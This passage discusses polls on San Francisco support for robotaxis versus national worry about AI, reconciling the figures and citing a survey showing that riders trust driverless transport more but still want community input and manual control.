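The AP-NORC result is compatible with 67% support for the cars in San Francisco. The polls asked about different things, more than a year apart, and most of the people AP-NORC questioned live far from any robotaxi. A San Franciscan can also support the cars and think that AI is moving too fast. If 64% of the city's voters thought so, as in the national poll, at least 31% would hold both opinions, because 67% and 64% add up to 131%. San Franciscans may be less worried than other Americans, but the overlap is probably still large.

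The two opinions are consistent because a robotaxi is among the easiest AI systems to judge. It does one familiar job in public, under a permit that the state can withdraw, and a bad trip is over when the rider gets out. People who fear for office jobs, or fear AI systems that nobody can control, learn little about either risk from an uneventful ride across town.

Batur and Pendyala's survey is the best evidence on whether riding in a driverless car changes people's wider views. People who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as others to trust AI-powered transportation as more reliable and to support public investment in it. But they were just as likely as others to want communities to have a say in how transportation uses AI, and to want the option of taking manual control. Three in four Americans wanted each.
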